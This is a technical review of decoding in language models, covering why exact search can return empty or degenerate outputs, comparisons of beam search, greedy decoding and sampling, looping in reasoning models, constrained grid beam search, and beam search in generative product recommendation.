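The table suggests that GPT-2's total probability for repetitive loops was about right. Sampling, which reproduces the model's own rates, produced loops in 0.22% of passages, slightly less often than people did. But because there are far fewer ways to loop than to write normally, a single loop can be more probable than any single normal text.

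### One bad text against many good ones

Yoshida and colleagues showed that this can happen even to a model that matches its training data perfectly. Suppose a task has $N$ equally good outputs, but a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$. A bad output becomes the mode when

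$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}.$$

A simple sentence might have 20 good translations, in which case the most probable output is bad only if more than a third of the data is bad. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and then a bad share of $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough to make the most probable output bad. Sampling from a model that matched this data would almost never produce a bad output, but exact search would always return one. Giving the bad output the highest probability counts as a model error, but better training on the same data could not remove it.

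If this explanation is right, the mode should be empty more often for longer sentences, because they have more good translations, even if the model assigns a lower probability to an empty translation. Yoshida and colleagues found both patterns. In their Chinese-English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any one real translation must fall.

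They also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. LLaMA's mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's for 16% and Guanaco's for 7.7%. When LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. When Alpaca's or Guanaco's mode was empty, the instruction was usually an open-ended question, again as the explanation predicts. Alpaca and Guanaco also had other kinds of bad modes. For 46 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode often just copied part of the prompt.

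### Typical and most probable outcomes

Even without bad training data, the most probable text can be unlike nearly everything the model writes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, which has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence of 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they come up 13% of the time. About 94% of runs have between 85 and 95 heads. A run's total surprisal averages 47 bits, compared with 15 bits for 100 heads.

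This weakens one of Holtzman and colleagues' arguments. They treated the low probability of human text as a sign that something is wrong with maximising probability, but real text would be much less probable than the mode even under a perfect model, just as real tosses are less probable than 100 heads. Sampling is a better test of the model, because a perfect model's samples would have the same average surprisal as human text. GPT-2's samples averaged 4.5 bits per token, while human text averaged 3.6. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gap to the model giving too much total probability to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

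An untypical text isn't necessarily bad, either. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a source of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The numbers are the same as for the coin, so a typical story has ten misspellings, while the most probable stories have none. (Yoshida and colleagues give the chance of a story without errors as $10^{-100}$, but it is $0.9^{100}$, again about 1 in 38,000.) Here searching for the mode gives a better text than sampling does. The mode avoids noise that consists of many different small errors, but if the noise consists of the same few bad outputs, the mode may be one of them.

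Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the model's average for that prompt. They expected text well below the average to be dull and text well above it to be hard to follow. To test this, they had five annotators rate each text in a set of stories and news summaries written by people and models. The best-rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the average more often than random samples did. The worst-rated texts mostly had far less surprisal, even after adjusting for length.

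The ratings fit the proposal, but they don't show that readers dislike low surprisal itself. The comparison included greedy and beam search, whose low-surprisal output is often repetitive, and readers may have disliked the repetition instead. Meister and colleagues also caution that the formal theory of typical outcomes requires a process that never stops and has stable statistics. Language models depend on everything written so far and do stop, so the coin is only an analogy.

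### Good modes beneath the bad ones

If only a few odd outputs are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should leave a good output as the mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable translation of one exact length at a time, up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source. A story-writing model gave similar results. Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum length had worked less well because the search could still choose the shortest texts above the limit.

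Exact search was too slow for longer texts and could not screen out other kinds of bad output. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to estimate, from a partial text, how likely the finished text was to be acceptable, and added the logarithm of this estimate to the beam search score. On 248 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the output of this method 55% of the time and that of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time.

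This is weaker evidence for the mode than the exact searches, because the classifier was trained on another model's scores for answer quality and so steered the search towards good answers as well as away from empty or repetitive ones. The exact searches covered only short texts, but they do show that highly probable text can be good, which many researchers had come to doubt. To find it, a program first needs a way to identify which outputs to exclude.

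### Beam search as exact search with a penalty

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell started from the opposite puzzle. If beam search works well even though it fails to find the mode, perhaps there is some other goal that it achieves exactly. They added a penalty to the usual score:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \left( u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v) \right)^2.$$

Here $u_t(v)$ is the surprisal of token $v$ at step $t$, given the text so far. The penalty is zero when every token is the most probable one at its step, and it grows with each less probable token. Its weight is $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the best text is the mode, and when $\lambda$ is large enough the best text is the greedy one.

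In the toy model, with logarithms to base 2, the best text is Cy, the mode, when $\lambda$ is below about 0.6, Bx when it is between 0.6 and 1.9, and Ax, the greedy text, when it is above 1.9. Beam search with $k = 2$ also returns Bx. Explaining beam search in general this way requires a version of the penalty that applies to sets of $k$ texts. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell proved that, as the weight of that penalty grows without limit, the best set is the one that beam search of width $k$ finds.

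They connected the penalty to the uniform information density hypothesis, a psycholinguistic theory that when the grammar offers a choice, speakers prefer the version that spreads surprisal more evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional "that" signals that a clause is coming, so the next word is less surprising. In the toy model, the mode has 2 bits of surprisal on its first token and none on its second, while the greedy text has 1.3 and 1.0. An empty translation is extremely uneven, with all its surprisal at the first step.

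In their translation experiments, exact search with a stronger penalty came close to the quality of ordinary beam search. Translations with more even surprisal also tended to score higher on BLEU. The penalties also kept quality from falling sharply with wide beams. At a width of 500, plain beam search scored 14.7 BLEU, while the best result with a penalty was 36.4.

The theorem explains little, because an unlimited penalty for departing from the locally best choice just means always making that choice. The experiments are more informative, but they don't show that evenness is the cause. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell also tried penalties that measure only how much surprisal varies, and these worked least well. The more successful ones also penalised high surprisal. The benefit may come simply from avoiding very improbable tokens, such as an end marker at the start of a translation.

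Open-ended writing is harder to reconcile with the theory. When text repeats in a loop, surprisal is close to zero at nearly every token, so it is almost perfectly even. Holtzman and colleagues found that surprisal varies much more in human text. Evenness may help to choose between translations of the same sentence, since they all have to convey roughly the same content, but a story can have even surprisal while conveying almost nothing. Whether even surprisal makes beam search resemble human speech is a question for psychology.

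### Do wide beams still harm large language models?

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers had largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing by 2026. Wang and colleagues still list repetition among its weaknesses. People who do use it with large language models tend to keep the beam narrow, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes widths of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient.

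Newer models still produce degenerate text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) prompted models without the formatting that normally marks a conversation, and 6.8% of the outputs were degenerate, often with long repeated phrases. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. The study used the models in an unusual way and didn't isolate the effect of search.

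*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct answer that greedy decoding had missed than to its own answer. On a puzzle about trains, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave its own answer a log-probability of −32.8 and the correct solution −52.6, so searching for more probable text would not have led to that solution. This was only one puzzle, though, and the researchers had supplied the wording of the correct solution. The model might have given the same solution a higher probability in its own words.

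Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They used beam search over whole reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, instead of single tokens. At width $k$, the model generated $k$ possible next steps for each of $k$ partial solutions, and the search kept the $k$ candidates out of $k^2$ with the lowest average surprisal per token. Because surprisal was averaged, short solutions had no automatic advantage. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic.

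Widening the beam from 1 to 4 barely changed Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9. When a model trained to recognise correct steps did the scoring, the same search improved accuracy for all three, so the harm came from the score rather than the search itself.

Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by the way a maximum behaves. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that one candidate is correct and better than the others by $\Delta$. Among $n$ candidates, the luckiest of the $n-1$ wrong ones gets a bonus of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, while the correct one gets no bonus on average. Widening the search is therefore safe only up to about

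$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. If the quality gap equals the typical error, that is fewer than three. If it is 2.33 times as large, it is 16, which corresponds to a beam of width 4. Unlike the bias towards short texts, this effect doesn't require any systematic fault in the model. Random errors are enough, because a wider search has more of them to choose from.

The formula assumes the hardest case, with only one correct candidate, so a real search may keep helping beyond the limit. The experiments stopped at width 4, where one subject took about a week on a single graphics chip. They did not test beams of hundreds of tokens, where the translation models had failed badly.

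## When is greedy decoding enough, and when does it get stuck?

Greedy decoding avoids the empty outputs that wide beam search can produce, because it searches too little to find them. With current language models, the usual alternative is sampling. The two are about equally accurate when answers are short, though greedy decoding is often slightly better. When a model writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before its answer), greedy decoding often makes it repeat itself in a loop and never reach an answer.

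### Why a peaked distribution narrows the gap

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, and its probabilities are accurate, so that options it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. If the four options have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time. Sampling picks an option of probability $p$ with probability $p$, and that option is right with probability $p$, so sampling's accuracy is the sum of the squares, $0.49 + 0.03 = 52\%$. If the distribution is more sharply peaked, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, greedy decoding scores 97% and sampling 94%, so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 3.

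Real models' probabilities are not perfectly accurate, but greedy decoding only needs the most probable option to be the one most often right. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proved a condition under which greedy decoding is optimal, and found that a 3-billion-parameter model met it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Greedy decoding scored 73.2%, while two sampling methods that exclude improbable tokens scored about 69% to 72%.

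The longer an answer is, the more likely a sample is to depart from the greedy text at some point. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, a sample matches the greedy text exactly only 13% of the time. Most departures change the wording but not the answer, so sampling and greedy decoding can still have nearly the same accuracy.

A model's training affects how peaked its distributions are. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, sampled answers to 300 competition mathematics problems at temperatures of 1 and 0.6. Lowering the temperature raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, from 24.1% to 39.2%. It made almost no difference for the newer Qwen3-4B (77.3% and 78.1%). The choice of decoding can therefore still matter after instruction tuning.

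Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers further narrows the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. Fan trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way for 150 steps. On 500 problems, its accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.4% at temperature 1, but only from 51.5% to 55.7% at temperature 0.6. Across five test sets, the trained model sampled at 0.6 scored within about 1.5 points of the original model with greedy decoding. Much of the benefit of training came from making sampled answers about as good as the original model's greedy answers.

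*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) notes that larger models have more steps with one clearly dominant token, which leaves fewer steps where the decoding procedure can change anything. It proposes sampling as usual unless the top token's probability is below 0.3, in which case that token is taken. The model is least certain at these steps, so a random draw is most likely to land on a poor token there. The rule improved results by up to about 3 percentage points, with smaller gains for larger models.

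### Greedy and sampled accuracy in current models

The usual way to get greedy decoding is to set the temperature to 0. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about long documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, well above the 25% expected if temperature made no difference. But with 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures typically differed by only about 2 points, while the best and worst models differed by over 70.

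According to the study, temperature 0 can also make models invent more answers, because at least one of the three higher temperatures gave fewer fabrications in 53% of the combinations. If temperature had no effect, this would happen 75% of the time by chance, so the 53% figure is not evidence against greedy decoding.

Smaller comparisons also found little difference between greedy decoding and sampling. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points. In *M-GATE* (2026), temperature 0 and the default setting gave equivalent scores for four of five models on grammar and four of five on translation. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference for any of eleven models. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025), a system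 that combines several models scored 80.4% on programming tasks with greedy decoding and 79.3% with the providers' default sampling.

### Why evaluators use it, and whether it is deterministic

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, so an evaluator can compare models after a single run without random variation from sampling. *Multi-LLM Orchestration* uses it for this reason. With sampling, a precise result requires repeated runs. If a model gets a question right half the time, estimating its accuracy from four samples has a standard error of 25 percentage points. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), which studies individual questions, typically draws 1,500 samples at each temperature, which reduces the error to 1.3 points.

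In practice, greedy decoding is only roughly deterministic. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the program handles at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

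The document study compared two makes of chip at temperature 0. For six of the models, overall accuracy differed by 0.3 to 0.9 points. One model's rate of invented answers was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same kind of chip. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had a model continue the same unfinished solution five times with greedy decoding. The five runs produced two different texts, one that reached the right answer and one that missed a case.

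### Where greedy decoding falls behind

A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, though many small ones learn by imitating a larger model's output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, learned from text written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Fan found that it solved 61.7% of the 300 mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model without reasoning training, which solved 12.7% and 31.5%, respectively.

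*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on six mathematics benchmarks. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its parameters stored in only 2 bits each, which saves memory but damages the model.

| Model and test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
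| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 300 problems (Fan) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, six benchmarks (Jiang and colleagues) | 38.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 300 problems (Fan) | 12.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six benchmarks (Jiang and colleagues) | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-32B at 2 bits (*Extreme Low-Bit Inference*) | 60.6% | 65.0% |

The second row overstates the gap somewhat, because Jiang and colleagues let sampled responses run to 32,768 tokens but stopped greedy ones at 12,288. The two results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B point in opposite directions. On MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 math problems, Fan measured a greedy accuracy of 9.4%, while Jiang and colleagues measured 40.6% on 150 of the same problems. The prompt or some other detail of the setup must therefore matter a great deal. Fan's low figure reflects the 63% of greedy responses that got stuck repeating text.

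Many of the lost points come from responses that never finish. In Fan's test, 92% of the R1-Distill model's greedy failures hit the length limit. More than half of those responses became correct when Fan cut them off at some earlier point and forced the model to answer. This measure is optimistic because it counts a success at any of several cutting points, but it suggests the model had often done the necessary reasoning.

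Failure to finish also makes greedy scores erratic. Jiang and colleagues trained the R1-Distill model in ten ways, four times each, changing only the random seed between repeats. Across each set of four, the standard deviation of the average score was at most 1.7 points with sampling, but between 2.0 and 9.6 points with greedy decoding. For such a model, a single greedy run is a poor basis for comparison, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws.

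### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues measured looping on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped with greedy decoding.

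| Model | Learned from | Greedy responses that loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (the teacher) | 4% |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose and mostly disappeared at the higher settings. Larger models looped less, and hard problems usually caused more loops than easy ones (51% versus 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B). The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

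The most informative result is that OpenThinker3 loops more often than QwQ-32B, the model whose output it learned to imitate. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues point to errors in learning as a key cause. The damaged Qwen3 models fit this explanation. With 2 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model looped in 28.8% of greedy responses and in 18.0% at a temperature of 0.6. The 8-billion-parameter model looped in 94.6% of greedy responses, and raising the temperature did not solve the problem.

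Non-reasoning models can also get stuck in loops. In the document study, with documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran to the maximum length in 14.1% of responses at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1.

### How an error in learning becomes a loop

To isolate the causes, Pipis and colleagues trained models of about 85 million parameters on an artificial task. Each problem is a graph with a start point, a junction next to it, and five paths from the junction to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, then writes a walk from the start to the goal, one point per token. In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. This roughly imitates a chain of thought that sometimes starts over.

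With these probabilities, greedy decoding would go straight to the goal, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3 at every step. But choosing the right path at the junction requires tracing the connections back from the goal, which the models failed to learn. A model that can't distinguish the right path from the other four does best in training by dividing the 0.7 equally, giving each of the five paths 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time it reaches the junction.

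In general, if an easy action has probability $p$ and the model can't distinguish among $n$ harder ones, greedy decoding chooses the easy action whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, three paths are enough. In mathematical reasoning, the easy action might be restating a known fact, and the hard one finding the next step of a proof. Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of problems, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With shorter paths, the models learned the right choice and the loops disappeared.

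The second way greedy decoding gets stuck doesn't require a difficult choice. In another version of the task, the training walks pick one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and start again if it was wrong. The correct probability of each path is 0.2, and the models learned this to within about 0.05. But the most probable path, though only slightly ahead, stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding kept returning to paths that had already failed and found the goal in only 44% of problems. The second most probable path also stayed the same on 60% of visits, although greedy decoding never chose it, so the persistence can't come only from the model copying its earlier choices.

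Once a loop begins, it can reinforce itself, as Holtzman and colleagues found in older models. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by making one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. The probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued.

### What temperature does and doesn't fix

In the second version of the task, sampling raises accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks are as short as a perfect model's. The learned probabilities were nearly right, and sampling stops tiny differences from deciding every choice.

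When the choice at the junction is hard, sampling breaks the loop, but the model still doesn't know which path to take. Pipis and colleagues also trained models on walks that sometimes explored a wrong path, so that the models could learn to search by trial and error. Greedy decoding still almost never reached the goal. At temperature 1, accuracy rose to 72%, but the average walk was 67 steps long, compared with 25 for a perfect model. Raising the temperature masked the looping but didn't fix its cause.

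Real models show something similar. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely loop but still write longer responses than their teacher. In one contest problem, the smaller student model got stuck restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from just before the final loop and had another model check them for a useful insight. At a temperature of 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations contained one, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. This fits the first mechanism, though a single problem can't show how many real loops that mechanism explains.

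Changing the training may work better. When the second version's training walks became slightly less likely to repeat a path, greedy decoding solved every problem without repeating any. It is an open question whether this works for full-sized reasoning models.

### Recommended settings

Most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference* gives 0.6 as the usual setting for Qwen's reasoning models. La Rosa (2026) writes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that most deployed systems default to a temperature between 0.6 and 1.0.

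Too much randomness can keep a model from finishing its answer, just as too little can. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 points, and the other seven lost at most 10. The lost points came from responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer.

### Greedy decoding from a different first token

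Greedy decoding can also go wrong at the first token. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, studied models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. With greedy decoding, these models tended to answer questions immediately, without reasoning. Wang and Zhou took the ten most probable first tokens and greedily decoded a complete answer from each. Some of the less probable first tokens led to a chain of thought.

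In the toy model, this procedure would produce Ax, Bx and Cy, including the mode that greedy decoding misses. Unlike beam search, it completes every opening before comparing any of them.

To choose among the ten answers, Wang and Zhou measured how far ahead the top token was at each token of the final answer. If the answer has $m$ tokens, and the two highest probabilities at token $t$ are $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$, the score is

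$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right).$$

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60, which scored 0.029. When the response started with "We", the tenth most probable opening, the model calculated that 16 glasses cost $80 at full price, subtracted a $16 discount, and got the correct answer of $64, which scored 0.994. A majority vote would have failed because most of the other openings also led to $60.

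On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, greedy decoding got 44% right. Choosing the most probable of the ten texts got 37%, and adjusting for length raised that to 51%. Choosing by $\Delta$ got 72%. On the full test, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 63.2% and the smaller Mistral-7B's from 9.9% to 25.1%. Mistral scored only 6.7% using beam search with a width of 10. Ordinary sampling helped little because the first token was nearly always the start of a direct answer.

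The method takes about ten times the computation of greedy decoding. Asking the model to reason step by step often took less computation and worked better. With that instruction, PaLM-2 Large got 75.1% with a single greedy answer. Instruction tuning also made many of the useful openings the most likely ones. It raised Mistral's greedy accuracy from 9.9% to 31.2% and reduced the gain from trying other openings from 15.2 to 7.0 points.

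Reasoning models now write a chain of thought by default, so searching for an opening that leads to one helps less. Reinforcement learning can make this change quickly. In Fan's experiments, 25 training steps raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4%. A variant that adjusted only about 40 tokens per step did just as well, mostly by changing the first tokens of the response so that the model stopped repeating the question.

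## When does searching for more probable text help?

Beam search has largely disappeared from conversation and creative writing, but it is still standard in several other uses of language models. These include translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output, and tasks where the output must satisfy a strict rule that a program can check. Beam search is also standard in recommendation systems that write a code of a few tokens for each product, because it directly produces the ranked list of products they need. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that beam search suits tasks with a fairly predictable output length, and is less suited to dialogue and stories. Even then, finding more probable text usually helps only to the extent that the model assigns higher probability to better text.

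### Translation and speech

In translation, a small beam can keep a good opening that greedy decoding would miss. The gain is usually modest (one BLEU point in Stahlberg and Byrne's test), and much wider beams reduce quality.

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* measured how the gain from a wider beam varies between languages. The researchers used NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, to translate 997 English sentences into 124 languages at beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They scored each translation by how many short runs of characters it shared with a human translation. For about half of the languages, translations scored highest at width 7, and for the rest at a narrower width.

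For 52 of the target languages and seven source languages, the researchers also compared beam search of width 7 with greedy decoding. The probability of the output rose most for languages that have little text on the web, have complex word forms, or tend to put verbs after their objects, as Japanese does. But quality rose most for languages with plenty of text on the web. The language features explained 53% of the variation in probability gains but only 9% of the variation in quality gains.

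In the languages with the least training data, greedy decoding therefore misses translations that are much more probable than its own, but finding them improves quality less than it does in other languages. One likely reason is that the model's probabilities are a poorer guide to quality in those languages, although the study didn't test this.

In speech recognition, the recording restricts the output even more tightly, since a transcript should contain only the words spoken. Many recognisers also add a score from a separate language model trained on text. "Their" and "there" sound the same, and "there" may score higher until the next word is "house". Greedy decoding would already have chosen "there", but a beam of width 2 can keep both options. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, used a beam of width 5 because greedy decoding fell into repetition loops more often.

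### Output that must satisfy a rule

Some outputs have to meet a condition exactly. A translation may have to use a company's approved term, or a program may accept only commands from a fixed list. Greedy decoding can make such a condition impossible to meet. Suppose the toy model has to write a text that contains C. Greedy decoding starts with A, and C never occurs in second place, so the text can't contain C.

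A program can avoid dead ends by checking before each step which tokens can still lead to a valid text and excluding the rest. But the only valid continuation may be very improbable. If Az and Cy are the only valid texts, both A and C pass the check. Greedy decoding takes A and then has to add z, which gives a sequence probability of 0.08. Beam search with $k = 2$ keeps both A and C and finds Cy, which has a probability of 0.25.

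Grid beam search (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) guarantees that the output contains certain words. It keeps a separate beam for each number of required words already written. With five required words, each a single token, there are six beams, for texts containing zero to five of them. A text that has just used an awkward required word therefore isn't ranked against fluent texts that contain none of the five. Any text can move to the next beam by adding a missing word, and the search takes its answer from the beam for texts that contain all five. A more thorough method keeps a beam for every combination of required words used so far, which means 32 beams for five words and 1,024 for ten.

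Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, showed that grid beam search tends to leave rare required words until last. Texts that have used the same number of required words share a beam, regardless of which words they are. Suppose one required word has an average probability of 0.1 and another 0.001. Using the common word first lowers a text's log-probability by about 2.3 (with natural logarithms), while using the rare word first lowers it by 6.9, so the search tends to drop the text with the rare word. But each text must eventually include both words, which lowers its log-probability by 9.2 on average in either order.

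Their correction ranks texts by

$$\ln P(\text{text so far}) + \sum_{w \text{ missing}} \ln p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the average probability of word $w$ across the next-token distributions computed so far. This adds the kind of estimate of what is still to come that A* uses and ordinary beam search lacks. The estimate can be wrong in a particular context, so the search may still miss the best text.

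Papay and Klinger had a model with 1.1 billion parameters write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each of which had to include five randomly chosen words. A negative correlation in the table means that rarer words came later.

| Method | Correlation between word frequency and position | Average log-probability | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid beam search | −0.10 | −60.8 | 21.2 |
| Corrected grid beam search | 0.03 (not significant) | −60.5 | 22.0 |
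| One beam per combination | 0.02 (not significant) | −58.4 | 46.6 |

The correction made the texts only slightly more probable. It had a larger effect in a second test, where Llama-3.1 8B had to use related words in any grammatical form. The correlation went from −0.28 to −0.06, and the average log-probability rose by more than 1, which makes a typical text over 2.7 times as probable.

Neither test measured whether the sentences read better. Papay and Klinger left the required words out of the prompt so that only the search could introduce them. In preliminary tests, including the words in the prompt changed their average probabilities so much that the correction worked erratically.

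### How a product becomes a short code

Several companies now use language models to choose which products to show a customer. The model reads a search query or a history of purchases and writes the code of a product that the customer may want. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the e-commerce company makes these codes for a catalogue of billions of products.

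One model first turns each product into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar products get similar lists. A clustering program finds 8,192 typical lists, and the one nearest to the product's list determines the first token of its code. The program subtracts that typical list from the product's list, matches the remainder to one of 8,192 typical remainders to get the second token, and repeats this for the third. If each list had one number instead of 768, this would be like writing 738 as 700 + 40 − 2. The first token covers a broad group of products, and the later ones narrow it down. Three tokens allow about 550 billion codes, although similar products sometimes share one.

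Beam search suits these codes. They are all the same length, so short outputs have no advantage, and three tokens are too few for a loop. The program can exclude every code that doesn't belong to a product. One search also returns a ranked list, so the beam must be at least as wide as the list is long. *Optimize the Cob, Then the Kernel* reports that widths can exceed a thousand.

The set of valid codes can change from one request to the next. *Generative Retrieval under Real-Time Supply Constraints in Local Commerce* (2026) deals with food delivery and local shops, where location, weather and traffic affect what a customer can order. Excluding unavailable items during the search, instead of afterwards, keeps them from taking up places in the beam.

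### Search errors and model errors in recommendation

*Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) points out that when beam search drops the beginning of a code, it loses every product whose code starts that way. A beginning shared by many mediocre candidates can outrank one that leads to a single excellent candidate, as with A and C in the toy model.

When a catalogue is small, a program can compute the probability of every product and check which ones beam search missed. *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (Yao and Zhu, 2026) did this for recommenders trained on Amazon data about beauty products, sports goods and toys, with about 12,000 to 18,000 products in each category. A beam of width 50 found between 88% and 99% of the model's ten most probable products. The search had dropped every missed product at the first token.

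Yao and Zhu then divided the same amount of search unevenly. Instead of keeping 50 partial codes after each of the first three tokens, they kept 100 after the first, 30 after the second and 20 after the third. For one of the sports models, this raised the share of the top ten found from 88.4% to 99.3%. Keeping the most codes after the second or third token instead lowered the share to 74.9%.

The better search hardly improved the recommendations. The top ten included the product the user chose next for 677 of 35,598 users, up from 659. Most of the remaining misses are model errors, because the search now found nearly everything the model ranked highly, and the right product was seldom among those items.

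In *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied beam search on three datasets. When the user's next choice was missing from the top ten, the beam had dropped its code within the first two steps in 91.9% to 96.6% of cases. On the beauty data, with a beam width of 20, the right code survived the first step for 43.6% of users, the second for 14.3% and the whole search for 10.1%.

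A wider beam would probably not recover most of the missing products. Yao and Zhu found that a beam of 50 on the beauty data lost about 87% of the right products in the first two steps while keeping 89% of the model's own top ten. In most cases the model had given the right product a low probability, and improbable codes tend to drop out early. Sun, Li and colleagues improved the results by changing the training. When they trained the model to predict the first token better, the share of complete codes that survived stayed at 10.1%, but training it on the first two tokens together raised the share to about 11.8%.

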